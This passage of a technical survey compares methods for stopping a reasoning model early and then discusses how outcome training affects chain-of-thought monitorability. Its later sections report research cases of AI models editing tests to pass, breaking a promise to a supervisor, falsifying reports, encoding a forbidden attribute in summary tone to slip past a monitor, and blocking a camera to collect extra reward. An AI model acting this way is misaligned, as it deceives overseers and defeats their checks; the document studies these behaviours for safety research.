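| School arithmetic, Qwen3-32B | 33.6 | 38.5 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7 | 8.1 | 25.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7 | 6.1 | 19.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B | 31.1 | 16.6 | 26.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4 | 25.6 | 19.2 |
| Average of all 15 combinations | 20.5 | 12.5 | 22.7 |

LearnStop beat the single-signal rules in 13 of the 15 combinations. Sharing one error allowance put the four rules at some disadvantage, but the agreement rule also lost to LearnStop in 13 combinations when tested alone. A single signal can be strong even when the answer is wrong, so a rule that uses only one can meet the 5 percent limit only with a strict threshold, which rarely lets it stop early.

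The static budget is a much stronger baseline. It saved more than LearnStop in 8 of the 15 combinations, including all four on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. LearnStop's advantage was clearest on free-form mathematics with the two Qwen3 models, where it saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the static budget, with accuracy 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning.

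The difference on MMLU-Pro comes largely from questions that full reasoning also gets wrong, which make up 18 to 41 percent of the set. A budget can cut off all the long reasoning on these questions without losing any correct answers. Such questions are just as common on GPQA Diamond, but some correct answers come so late that a budget has to be very long to keep them.

This also explains a choice that Dong and colleagues made in training. LearnStop's label is "safe to stop", which is false only where the forced answer is wrong and full reasoning would be right. When they trained the same classifier to predict whether the forced answer is correct, it saved 4 to 10 points less on the Qwen3 mathematics sets and fell further behind the budget on MMLU-Pro. This simpler label trains the stop model to continue on questions the reasoner will never solve. However, the simpler label did better in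 three combinations.

The ranking also changes from one setting to another. As the permitted loss rises from 5 to 20 percent, the better choice between LearnStop and the budget changes at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations. When finished rules were moved to a different benchmark, both LearnStop and the budget broke the 5 percent limit in 18 of 44 cases, and in the worst cases they lost about half of all questions. Repeating the calibration on the new benchmark brought every case back under the limit.

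### When checking costs more than reasoning

Each forced answer took only 4 to 11 tokens on average. On a server that can branch from stored computations, generating those tokens is nearly all the extra work. But a customer of a commercial API may have to resend the question and the reasoning for every check, and once more to resume the chain.

Suppose that the question has 100 tokens, a re-sent token costs a quarter as much as a generated one, and a rule checks the reasoning after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens, stopping at the last check. The seven checks re-send 3,772 tokens and the six resumptions 2,648. Together these cost as much as 1,605 generated tokens, which is more than the reasoning costs. The total cost is equivalent to about 2,660 generated tokens, compared with about 1,310 for a static budget of 1,024 tokens, which re-sends the text once.

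At this price, LearnStop with 14 checkpoints saves nothing. On the Qwen3 mathematics sets, it loses its lead over the budget once a re-sent token costs 2.6 to 7.9 percent as much as a generated one. On school arithmetic with Qwen3-32B and only four checkpoints, it kept its lead up to 34 percent, though four checkpoints saved less than 14 when checks were free.

A stop model that reads activations avoids these repeated checks. Dong and colleagues tested a simple one, a linear classifier on one layer of Qwen3-8B. It saved 14.1 percent on MATH-500 when the compute for checks wasn't counted, far below LearnStop's 25.2 percent. When each reprocessed token counted as a quarter of a token, the classifier saved 9.5 percent, the budget saved 7.1 percent, and LearnStop saved nothing. These results are weak evidence about larger activation readers such as TERMINATOR or OS-Pruner, which use a trained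 copy of whole layers.

### When the full answer is defined differently

All these results depend on what counts as the answer from full reasoning. Dong and colleagues mainly used a forced answer at the end of the chain, then repeated the comparison with the answer the reasoner writes freely.

A different method performed best for two distilled DeepSeek models on school arithmetic. These models end their reasoning after fewer than 200 tokens and work out the solution in the answer, so forcing a short answer lowers their accuracy by 6 and 13 points.

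| Savings on school arithmetic | Static budget | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, forced final answer | 16.5% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B, free final answer | 9.4% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek 8B, forced final answer | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek 8B, free final answer | 5.2% | 6.9% |

With free answers, full reasoning solves more questions, so limiting it with a budget can lose more correct answers. Stopping early also avoids generating the long written solution. The ranking stayed the same in the other 13 combinations, but a comparison that ignores where a model works out its answer can pick the wrong rule.

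### How much room there is for better stopping

To see how much better a perfect rule could do than these, Guan and colleagues used hindsight to compute limits for three strategies. They had six reasoners write 16 chains for each question, cut the chains about every 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers at each cut. From these records they could find the best possible decisions for any given average number of tokens.

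| Strategy | Share of the full token budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decide per question whether to reason at all | 71.4% | about 73% |
| Set a token limit per question | 35.0% | about 76% |
| Choose a stopping point in each chain | 14.2% | about 81% |

Full reasoning reached 72.3 percent. The order of the three strategies is mathematically guaranteed, because each one can imitate the one above it. The experiment shows how large the gaps are, and they favour decisions made while the chain is running. Chains for the same question differ so much that a limit set in advance fits some of them badly.

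The 81 percent is too optimistic a target, however. Suppose a chain's true accuracy is 0.5 at all 32 cuts. With 16 sampled answers per cut, the highest measured accuracy will still be about 0.75 by chance, and choosing in hindsight selects that cut. Guan and colleagues also left out the computation needed to produce a stop signal. One published method for each strategy, adapted to the same records, fell short of that strategy's limit. There is room for improvement, but nobody knows how much of it a method could achieve from the prefix alone.

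### Training the end-of-reasoning token

The other way to avoid a separate model is to improve the stop decision that the reasoner already makes. In Settle, Brown and colleagues use the stability labels described earlier, with y = 1 where the forced answer no longer changes and y = 0 before that. They train the probability p that the reasoner's next token is the end-of-reasoning token. The loss for a chain is

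−Σ [w × y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)] + λ × Σ KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The first sum is over the checkpoints, and the second is over all other positions in the chain and the answer. At each of those other positions, KL is the average of ln(π₀(token) / π(token)) under the original model π₀. It is 0 if the trained model π gives every token the same probability as π₀ does, and it grows as the two models' probabilities become more different.

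The weight w determines how eager the model becomes. Suppose that among prefixes that look alike to the model, a share s are stable. Setting the derivative of the first sum to zero gives the best probability:

p = ws / (ws + 1 − s)

For s = 0.9, the probability of stopping at each checkpoint is 0.47 with w = 0.10 and 0.69 with w = 0.25. At 0.47, the reasoning ends after about two checkpoints on average. For s = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.20, so a small w makes the model wait until stability is quite likely.

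Training took 56 minutes on one GPU for Qwen3-4B, with 1,000 chains from 50 problems. It adjusts a small set of added weights, which the software then merges into the model. No extra network runs afterwards. Brown and colleagues tested the result on MATH-500 against several alternatives with the same reasoner, counting unfinished chains as wrong:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, including DEER's checks |
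|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.9% | 4,828 |
| Imitating chains cut at the first stable answer | 87.5% | 2,345 |
| Imitating the shortest correct chains | 94.1% | 4,493 |
| DEER, up to 100 checks | 94.8% | 3,153 |
| Settle, w = 0.10 | 94.4% | 2,904 |
| Settle, w = 0.25 | 93.6% | 2,355 |

The gain over the original model comes from finishing within the token limit. If unfinished chains also get a forced answer, the original model reaches 95.2 percent and Settle with w = 0.10 reaches 94.7 percent, so training lowered the score by half a point and reduced token use by 40 percent.

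The second row is the closest comparison. It uses the same chains and labels, and almost the same number of tokens as Settle with w = 0.25, but its accuracy is 6 points lower. Imitation trains every token of the shortened chain, including the reasoning in chains that went wrong, while Settle trains only the decision to stop. A KL penalty helps imitation too. The strongest one tested raised accuracy to 93.0 percent, but it also raised the length to 3,884 tokens.

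Settle needs the penalty. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.03 percent. Presumably the end-of-reasoning token also became more likely at positions near the checkpoints and in the answer, because nothing in the loss kept the model's predictions there from changing. The penalty's exact strength matters much less, as accuracy stayed between 93.0 and 94.0 percent across an eightfold range of λ.

Training also made the token's probability informative. The trained model ranked the stable correct answer higher 83 percent of the time, compared with only 53 percent for the original model in the same test. Even among answers that were already correct after the same number of tokens, it ranked the one that would stay correct higher 70 percent of the time.

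Token savings carried over to other benchmarks more reliably than accuracy did. On olympiad problems, accuracy rose by 3.8 points with 36 percent fewer tokens. It fell by 2.6 points on AMC 2023 and by 3.7 points on Minerva, a set of quantitative questions where Settle cut token use by half.

### Other ways to change the reasoner

Some methods split the decision to stop between the reasoner and a separate component. As Brown and colleagues describe it, ESTAR uses imitation and then reinforcement learning to train the reasoner to propose a stop with a special token. A separate classifier accepts or rejects each proposal. With this design, the classifier needs to run only when the reasoner proposes a stop, but training still changes the reasoner.

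Halt Vector starts from steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It then trains small additions to the attention layers until they reproduce the effect, so the model needs no steering while it runs. Brown and colleagues adapted it to Qwen3-4B, where it reached 93.8 percent on MATH-500 with 4,165 tokens, a much smaller saving than Settle's. But on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model its inventors designed it for, Halt Vector reached 92.3 percent with 2,887 tokens, Settle 91.0 percent with 2,523, and DEER 89.4 percent with 2,329. The methods that used fewer tokens were also less accurate, so none of the three is clearly best.

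Training can also change how the reasoner writes, as LoCo does with its comparisons of continuations. AdaptThink uses reinforcement learning to teach the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to skip reasoning on easy questions.

### What separation costs and what it keeps

Three comparisons hold enough fixed to put a price on keeping the stop decision outside the reasoner.

The first comparison is between Settle and the separate controller mentioned in the opening section, a version of Learn-to-Stop's LSTM that Brown and colleagues trained on the same labels. The controller reached 90.5 percent on MATH-500 with 4,038 tokens, against Settle's 94.4 percent with 2,904. The gap is large, but separation isn't the only difference between the two methods. Settle can adjust attention throughout the reasoner, while the controller is a tiny network on top of the last layer. The controller's results also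 varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. DEER, which is also separate and has no training, beat the controller on both accuracy and token use, so the result is stronger evidence against this controller than against separate stopping in general.

The second comparison uses PUMA, a method from Min and colleagues. A trained detector looks for redundant steps, and PUMA then confirms the stop with forced answers. Brown and colleagues ran PUMA outside the reasoner and also trained the reasoner to imitate chains that end where PUMA would stop. The outside version reached 93.4 percent accuracy with 3,433 tokens, including the checks, and the trained-in version reached 93.1 percent with 2,803. Running PUMA outside the reasoner therefore used more tokens but did not reduce accuracy, although each version was run only once.

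For the third, Dong and colleagues compared AdaptThink with LearnStop on the same original DeepSeek model, using its freely written answers as the reference:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | AdaptThink: accuracy, tokens saved | LearnStop: accuracy, tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 89.0% | 90.4%, 36.4% | 86.0%, 19.6% |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 89.9%, 56.3% | 86.6%, 22.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.7% | 56.7%, 19.6% | 55.8%, 19.3% |

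Retraining does clearly better than a stop model on mathematics. It can produce a different, shorter solution, whereas a stop model can only cut short the one the reasoner was already writing. On MMLU-Pro the two save about the same, and a static budget saves more than either, at 28.5 percent with 55.9 percent accuracy.

None of these tests includes a large stop model trained on its payoff, such as OS-Pruner, so the disadvantage of keeping the stop model separate from the reasoner may be smaller than measured. On present evidence, there is a disadvantage on mathematics, and a developer who controls the weights and cares mainly about mathematics should probably retrain the reasoner.

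Keeping the controller separate from the reasoner lets an operator adjust it after training. Raising the LSTM controller's threshold moves it from 87.3 percent accuracy with 3,302 tokens to 93.4 percent with 4,817. By contrast, changing w to adjust Settle's balance requires another training run. The adjustable threshold also makes a guarantee practical. On 9.5 percent of all MMLU-Pro questions, the original model was right and AdaptThink was wrong. An operator who found such a loss with LearnStop could recalibrate, choose a stricter threshold or switch the rule off for those questions. With AdaptThink, the operator would have to retrain the model or go back to the original.

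## What outcome feedback does to the reasoning

People read chains of reasoning to check how a model reached its answer. Retraining the reasoner on its final answers may make the chains less useful for this, and accuracy and token counts don't measure that effect.

### Why rewarding answers could distort the text

Outcome feedback rewards a clear derivation and a private shorthand equally if both end in the right answer. If the shorthand leads to the right answer more often, training favours it, whether or not anyone can read it.

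This matters most for proposals that rely on the text for safety. In *Externalized Reasoning Oversight*, a post from August 2022, Tamera Lanham suggested having language models reason in writing and overseeing what they write. If the text showed a plan to deceive someone, software could stop the model before it acted. The proposal needs tests of whether the written reasoning produces the answer, models that pass those tests, and tools that recognise unacceptable reasoning. Lanham also considered training models on people's approval of their reasoning, but warned that this could teach models to disguise their reasoning.

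A commenter on the post argued that training a model to reach correct conclusions would make the words in its reasoning drift from their ordinary meaning, because packing more information into each token than people do improves the model's performance. A penalty for departing from human-like text might preserve only the appearance of human reasoning.

Ought, a research organisation, supported the proposal in a reply but added that the whole reasoning process should not be optimised on its result. Ought instead splits a task into steps that don't share the larger context, so each step can use only what it receives from the others. Similarly, in the system around the halter, the model that derived new statements never saw the question, so it couldn't argue backwards from it.

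Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that training a system end to end "messes with the meaning of the components". Its example is MuZero, a game-playing system in which one network looks like a model of how the game unfolds. Because training adjusts all the networks together to maximise reward, that network need not represent the game in any way a person could interpret. Similarly, if developers trained a reasoner and a stop model together on final answers, "stop" might no longer mean that the reasoning was complete.

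Ought admits that its approach may perform worse than end-to-end systems, since these have replaced more structured ones in vision and language. Commenters on Lanham's post raised the same problem, pointing out that many decisions are easier to make than to explain.

### What the measurements show

These were predictions, and the evidence since then is mixed. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model rate chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to produce the same output). Several frontier models scored high on both when tested on difficult benchmarks, so their reasoning had not drifted into a private language. However, the ratings describe ordinary behaviour and don't test whether a model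 could evade a monitor on purpose.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers sometimes made a model's reasoning reflect its internal computation better early in training. The effect depended on the training data, especially its diversity and whether it included instruction-following tasks. Better reasoning performance didn't imply more transparent reasoning. The gains came mainly from less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt. An overseer would most want the answers to depend more strongly on the written reasoning, but they did not.

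Outcome training may also teach a model to do whatever its grader rewards, even where its users or developers want something else. Ordinary tests can't detect this if the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. If the first copy is then more willing than the second to finish the task by any means, the model is following the grader.

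They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of one training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
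|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also covers neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the influence of the grader's preference grew during training, while preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

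Further support comes from two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, trained only on whether their code passed tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

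Højmark and colleagues caution that the o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and that the fine-tuning may have had side effects. Still, the documents alone don't easily explain the change between early and late versions, since both were given the same ones.

Reading the reasoning would have caught only part of this behaviour. In tests designed to reveal it, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in their reasoning in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, they took such an action without writing about the grader.

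### Confining outcome feedback to the stop model

Outcome feedback can train a separate stop model without applying this pressure to the reasoner. With the reasoner frozen, the feedback can only change where the chain ends.

The number of possible stopping points limits this influence. A choice among K options carries at most log₂ K bits, so a choice among 16 checkpoints carries at most 4. It carries less if some stops are more common than others. For example, if the stop model chooses one checkpoint 90 percent of the time and the other 15 equally often, the choice carries about 0.86 bits. Even if the model could stop at any of 8,192 tokens, its choice would carry at most 13 bits. By contrast, retraining the reasoner can change every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token could in principle carry 16.6 bits, or 16,600 bits for a chain of 1,000 tokens.

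The limit also applies to harm, because each chain has only 16 checkpoints. Suppose that 1 percent of the forced answers at each checkpoint are wrong but convincing. A stop model that picked such an answer whenever there was one would return it in at most 16 percent of chains. The real figure would be lower, since neighbouring checkpoints often give the same answer.

All of this follows from the design, without an experiment. But a small channel can still do damage, because 16 percent is far more than 1 percent and a yes-or-no decision is only one bit.

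Judges' mistakes can train the stop model to stop at the wrong point. Suppose that, in the tenant example, letter B confidently cites a law, but the next 1,000 tokens of reasoning show that the law doesn't apply. Letter C therefore leaves it out and sounds weaker. Judges who don't check the law prefer B, so the stop model learns to stop before the correction. The shortened chain then reads as an honest argument, with no sign that a correction is missing. An answer key would prevent this particular error, but there is no answer key for a letter. Judges' preference for longer answers can distort stops in the same way.

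Freezing makes such errors easier to find, because an operator can let a sample of stopped chains continue and see what stopping early left out. After retraining, the operator has no unaltered continuation for comparison unless they also keep the old model.

The argument is also limited because freezing a reasoner preserves whatever it has already learned. Most reasoners have had outcome training, so a stop model attached to the late version of o3 would inherit that version's tendency to follow the grader.

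Second, the limit of 4 bits applies to one chain. An agent that makes 20 decisions stops 20 times, for a total of up to 80 bits. Each stop can change the agent's action and the next page it sees, and therefore what it reasons about. MetaCtrl's controller exceeds the limit even within one chain, because it also adds sentences to the reasoning.

Third, the protection ends if developers later train the reasoner on the stop model's decisions. The stop model then acts as a grader, and the reasoner can learn to produce whatever triggers a stop. For example, the word "okay" becomes rarer around TERMINATOR's stops. If TERMINATOR relies on this cue, a reasoner rewarded for early stops could learn to appear finished by avoiding the word.

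Imitation can lead to the same result, though less obviously. To avoid running two models, a developer might fine-tune the reasoner on chains cut by the stop model. Each cut carries at most 4 bits, but 1,000 cut chains carry up to 4,000, and fine-tuning applies them to the weights that produce every token. Repeating the procedure with new chains adds more selection. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoner on chains cut by PUMA with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the reasoning remained a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. The risk is an inference from how training works, and no experiment described here measures it for stop models.

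### MONA: approving steps without rewarding their consequences

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, develops the idea behind Ought's restriction into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and presents both theory and experiments. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designer would not want.

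Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus all later ones:

r_i + γ × r_{i+1} + γ² × r_{i+2} + …

MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score:

r_i + a_i

An overseer sets the approval a_i by judging how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, before seeing what it leads to. An early action gains nothing from making a later reward easier to obtain. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer considers each step sensible.

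In the first experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that should pass them. The first step earns a reward if the tests are valid and correct, even if they are too easy. This reward has a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing the tests. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1, and that the model's code would pass 60 percent of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Without a discount, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, which removes this incentive. (The pass rates are invented.)

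The real models behaved accordingly. Each method had ten training runs, and both received the same supervision throughout. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced higher measured rewards but worse code on separate, high-quality tests, because the model had learned to write easy tests for itself.

The second experiment involves written reasoning. The model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. In this artificial dataset, nationality always predicts the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70 percent of the time.

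Ordinary reinforcement learning produced nearly perfect decisions, which require knowing the applicant's nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, and the correct decision was to accept, the model's summary cited a low ratio of debt to income as a strength. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, and the correct decision was to reject, the model wrote that the applicant had "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities in this way ruined the model's accuracy, which confirms that its decisions depended on them. With MONA, the model reached about 70 percent accuracy, and changing nationalities made no difference.

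This is the clearest measured case of the drift that Lanham's commenter predicted, although the text stayed readable. A person could follow such a summary and reach the same decision from it, so it might score well on both legibility and coverage. Rewarding the outcome was apparently enough to make the model hide the information, even without a penalty from the monitor. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They suspect that it already tended to avoid the subject before training.

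The third experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The task is meant to end after one box goes in, but an agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned this trick, but the MONA agent did not. With less accurate approval scores, agents needed to plan a little further ahead to do well, but some planning lengths still gave good performance without the trick.

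### What MONA costs

Training with MONA lowers measured reward almost by definition. In the loan task, it was about 70 percent rather than nearly 100, though the whole difference came from information the model was not supposed to use. The more serious loss is of good strategies that overseers don't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first thought was a mistake but that later proved brilliant. A model trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move.

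How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. The MONA paper proves that if approval equals the future reward an expert could expect after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. With perfect approval, it finds the best policy. Neither result is guaranteed with real overseers, and the researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient.

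MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. A step may contain a lot of hidden computation, so an overseer can approve its result without knowing how the model arrived at it.

Process feedback alone doesn't have MONA's effect. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that the main difference between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning is whether later rewards count towards earlier actions. Both methods used the same rewards for each step in the experiments, but models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still found the hacks. The three researchers also rule out step scores "reverse-engineered from outcomes", which excludes the common practice of judging a step by how many sampled continuations reach the right answer.

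### Is a stop decision trained on outcomes compatible with MONA?

Training on the expected payoff breaks MONA's rules because it credits "continue" with the result of later stops, so later rewards count towards earlier decisions. Training on separate labels avoids this but still relies on outcomes, which also breaks the rules. For example, the label "stable from here on" depends on answers the reasoner gave later.

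In MONA's loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with the result of letting a frozen model make the decision. The hack returned even though training counted only this score, with the model learning to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality. A stop model's labels similarly come from a frozen reasoner's answers.

A stop model writes nothing, so it can't slant a summary, but it can select which answer the reasoner gives by choosing when to stop. Suppose that the reasoner's forced answer switches between "accept" and "reject" in half of all loan applications, and that the stop model can read the applicant's nationality. Training on outcomes would teach it to stop at whichever answer the nationality predicts. If that answer were always correct, and the decisions in the other half were 70 percent accurate, overall accuracy would rise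 to 85 percent, while the visible reasoning discussed only cash flow. Choosing between the two answers takes one bit, well within the limit of four.

The example is hypothetical, but it suggests a precaution. An operator can remove the nationality from the text that a stop model reads. If the reasoner has read the nationality, removing it from the activations is much harder.

The reasoner can still follow MONA's rules even if the stop model doesn't. A developer could train the reasoner with approval for each step, freeze it, and then train a stop model on outcomes. Ought describes similar compromises, such as a search engine built from understandable parts in which a tiny network, fitted to user ratings, sets the weight of each part. In these designs, outcomes influence one narrow decision, but that decision can still matter a lot, as the loan example shows.

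The stop decision itself could also follow MONA's rules. An overseer would read the prefix at each checkpoint and judge whether stopping there was sensible, without seeing the forced answer's grade or what the reasoner wrote next. FlashThink's basic check has this form, with a language model as the overseer. If regret explains people's choices, as Knox and colleagues argue, their preferences between stopping and continuing already reflect the foresight MONA requires.

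Such an overseer would miss what outcomes show about a particular reasoner, such as a tendency to replace correct answers with wrong ones. The loss may be small in some cases, since training FlashThink's checker on outcomes added little to its savings on school arithmetic. Outcome labels are probably still worth using when there is a reliable answer key. For letters and advice, where the only outcome is a judge's opinion, the overseer's approval may be the safer signal, as long as the overseer reads the reasoning closely enough to notice what is missing.
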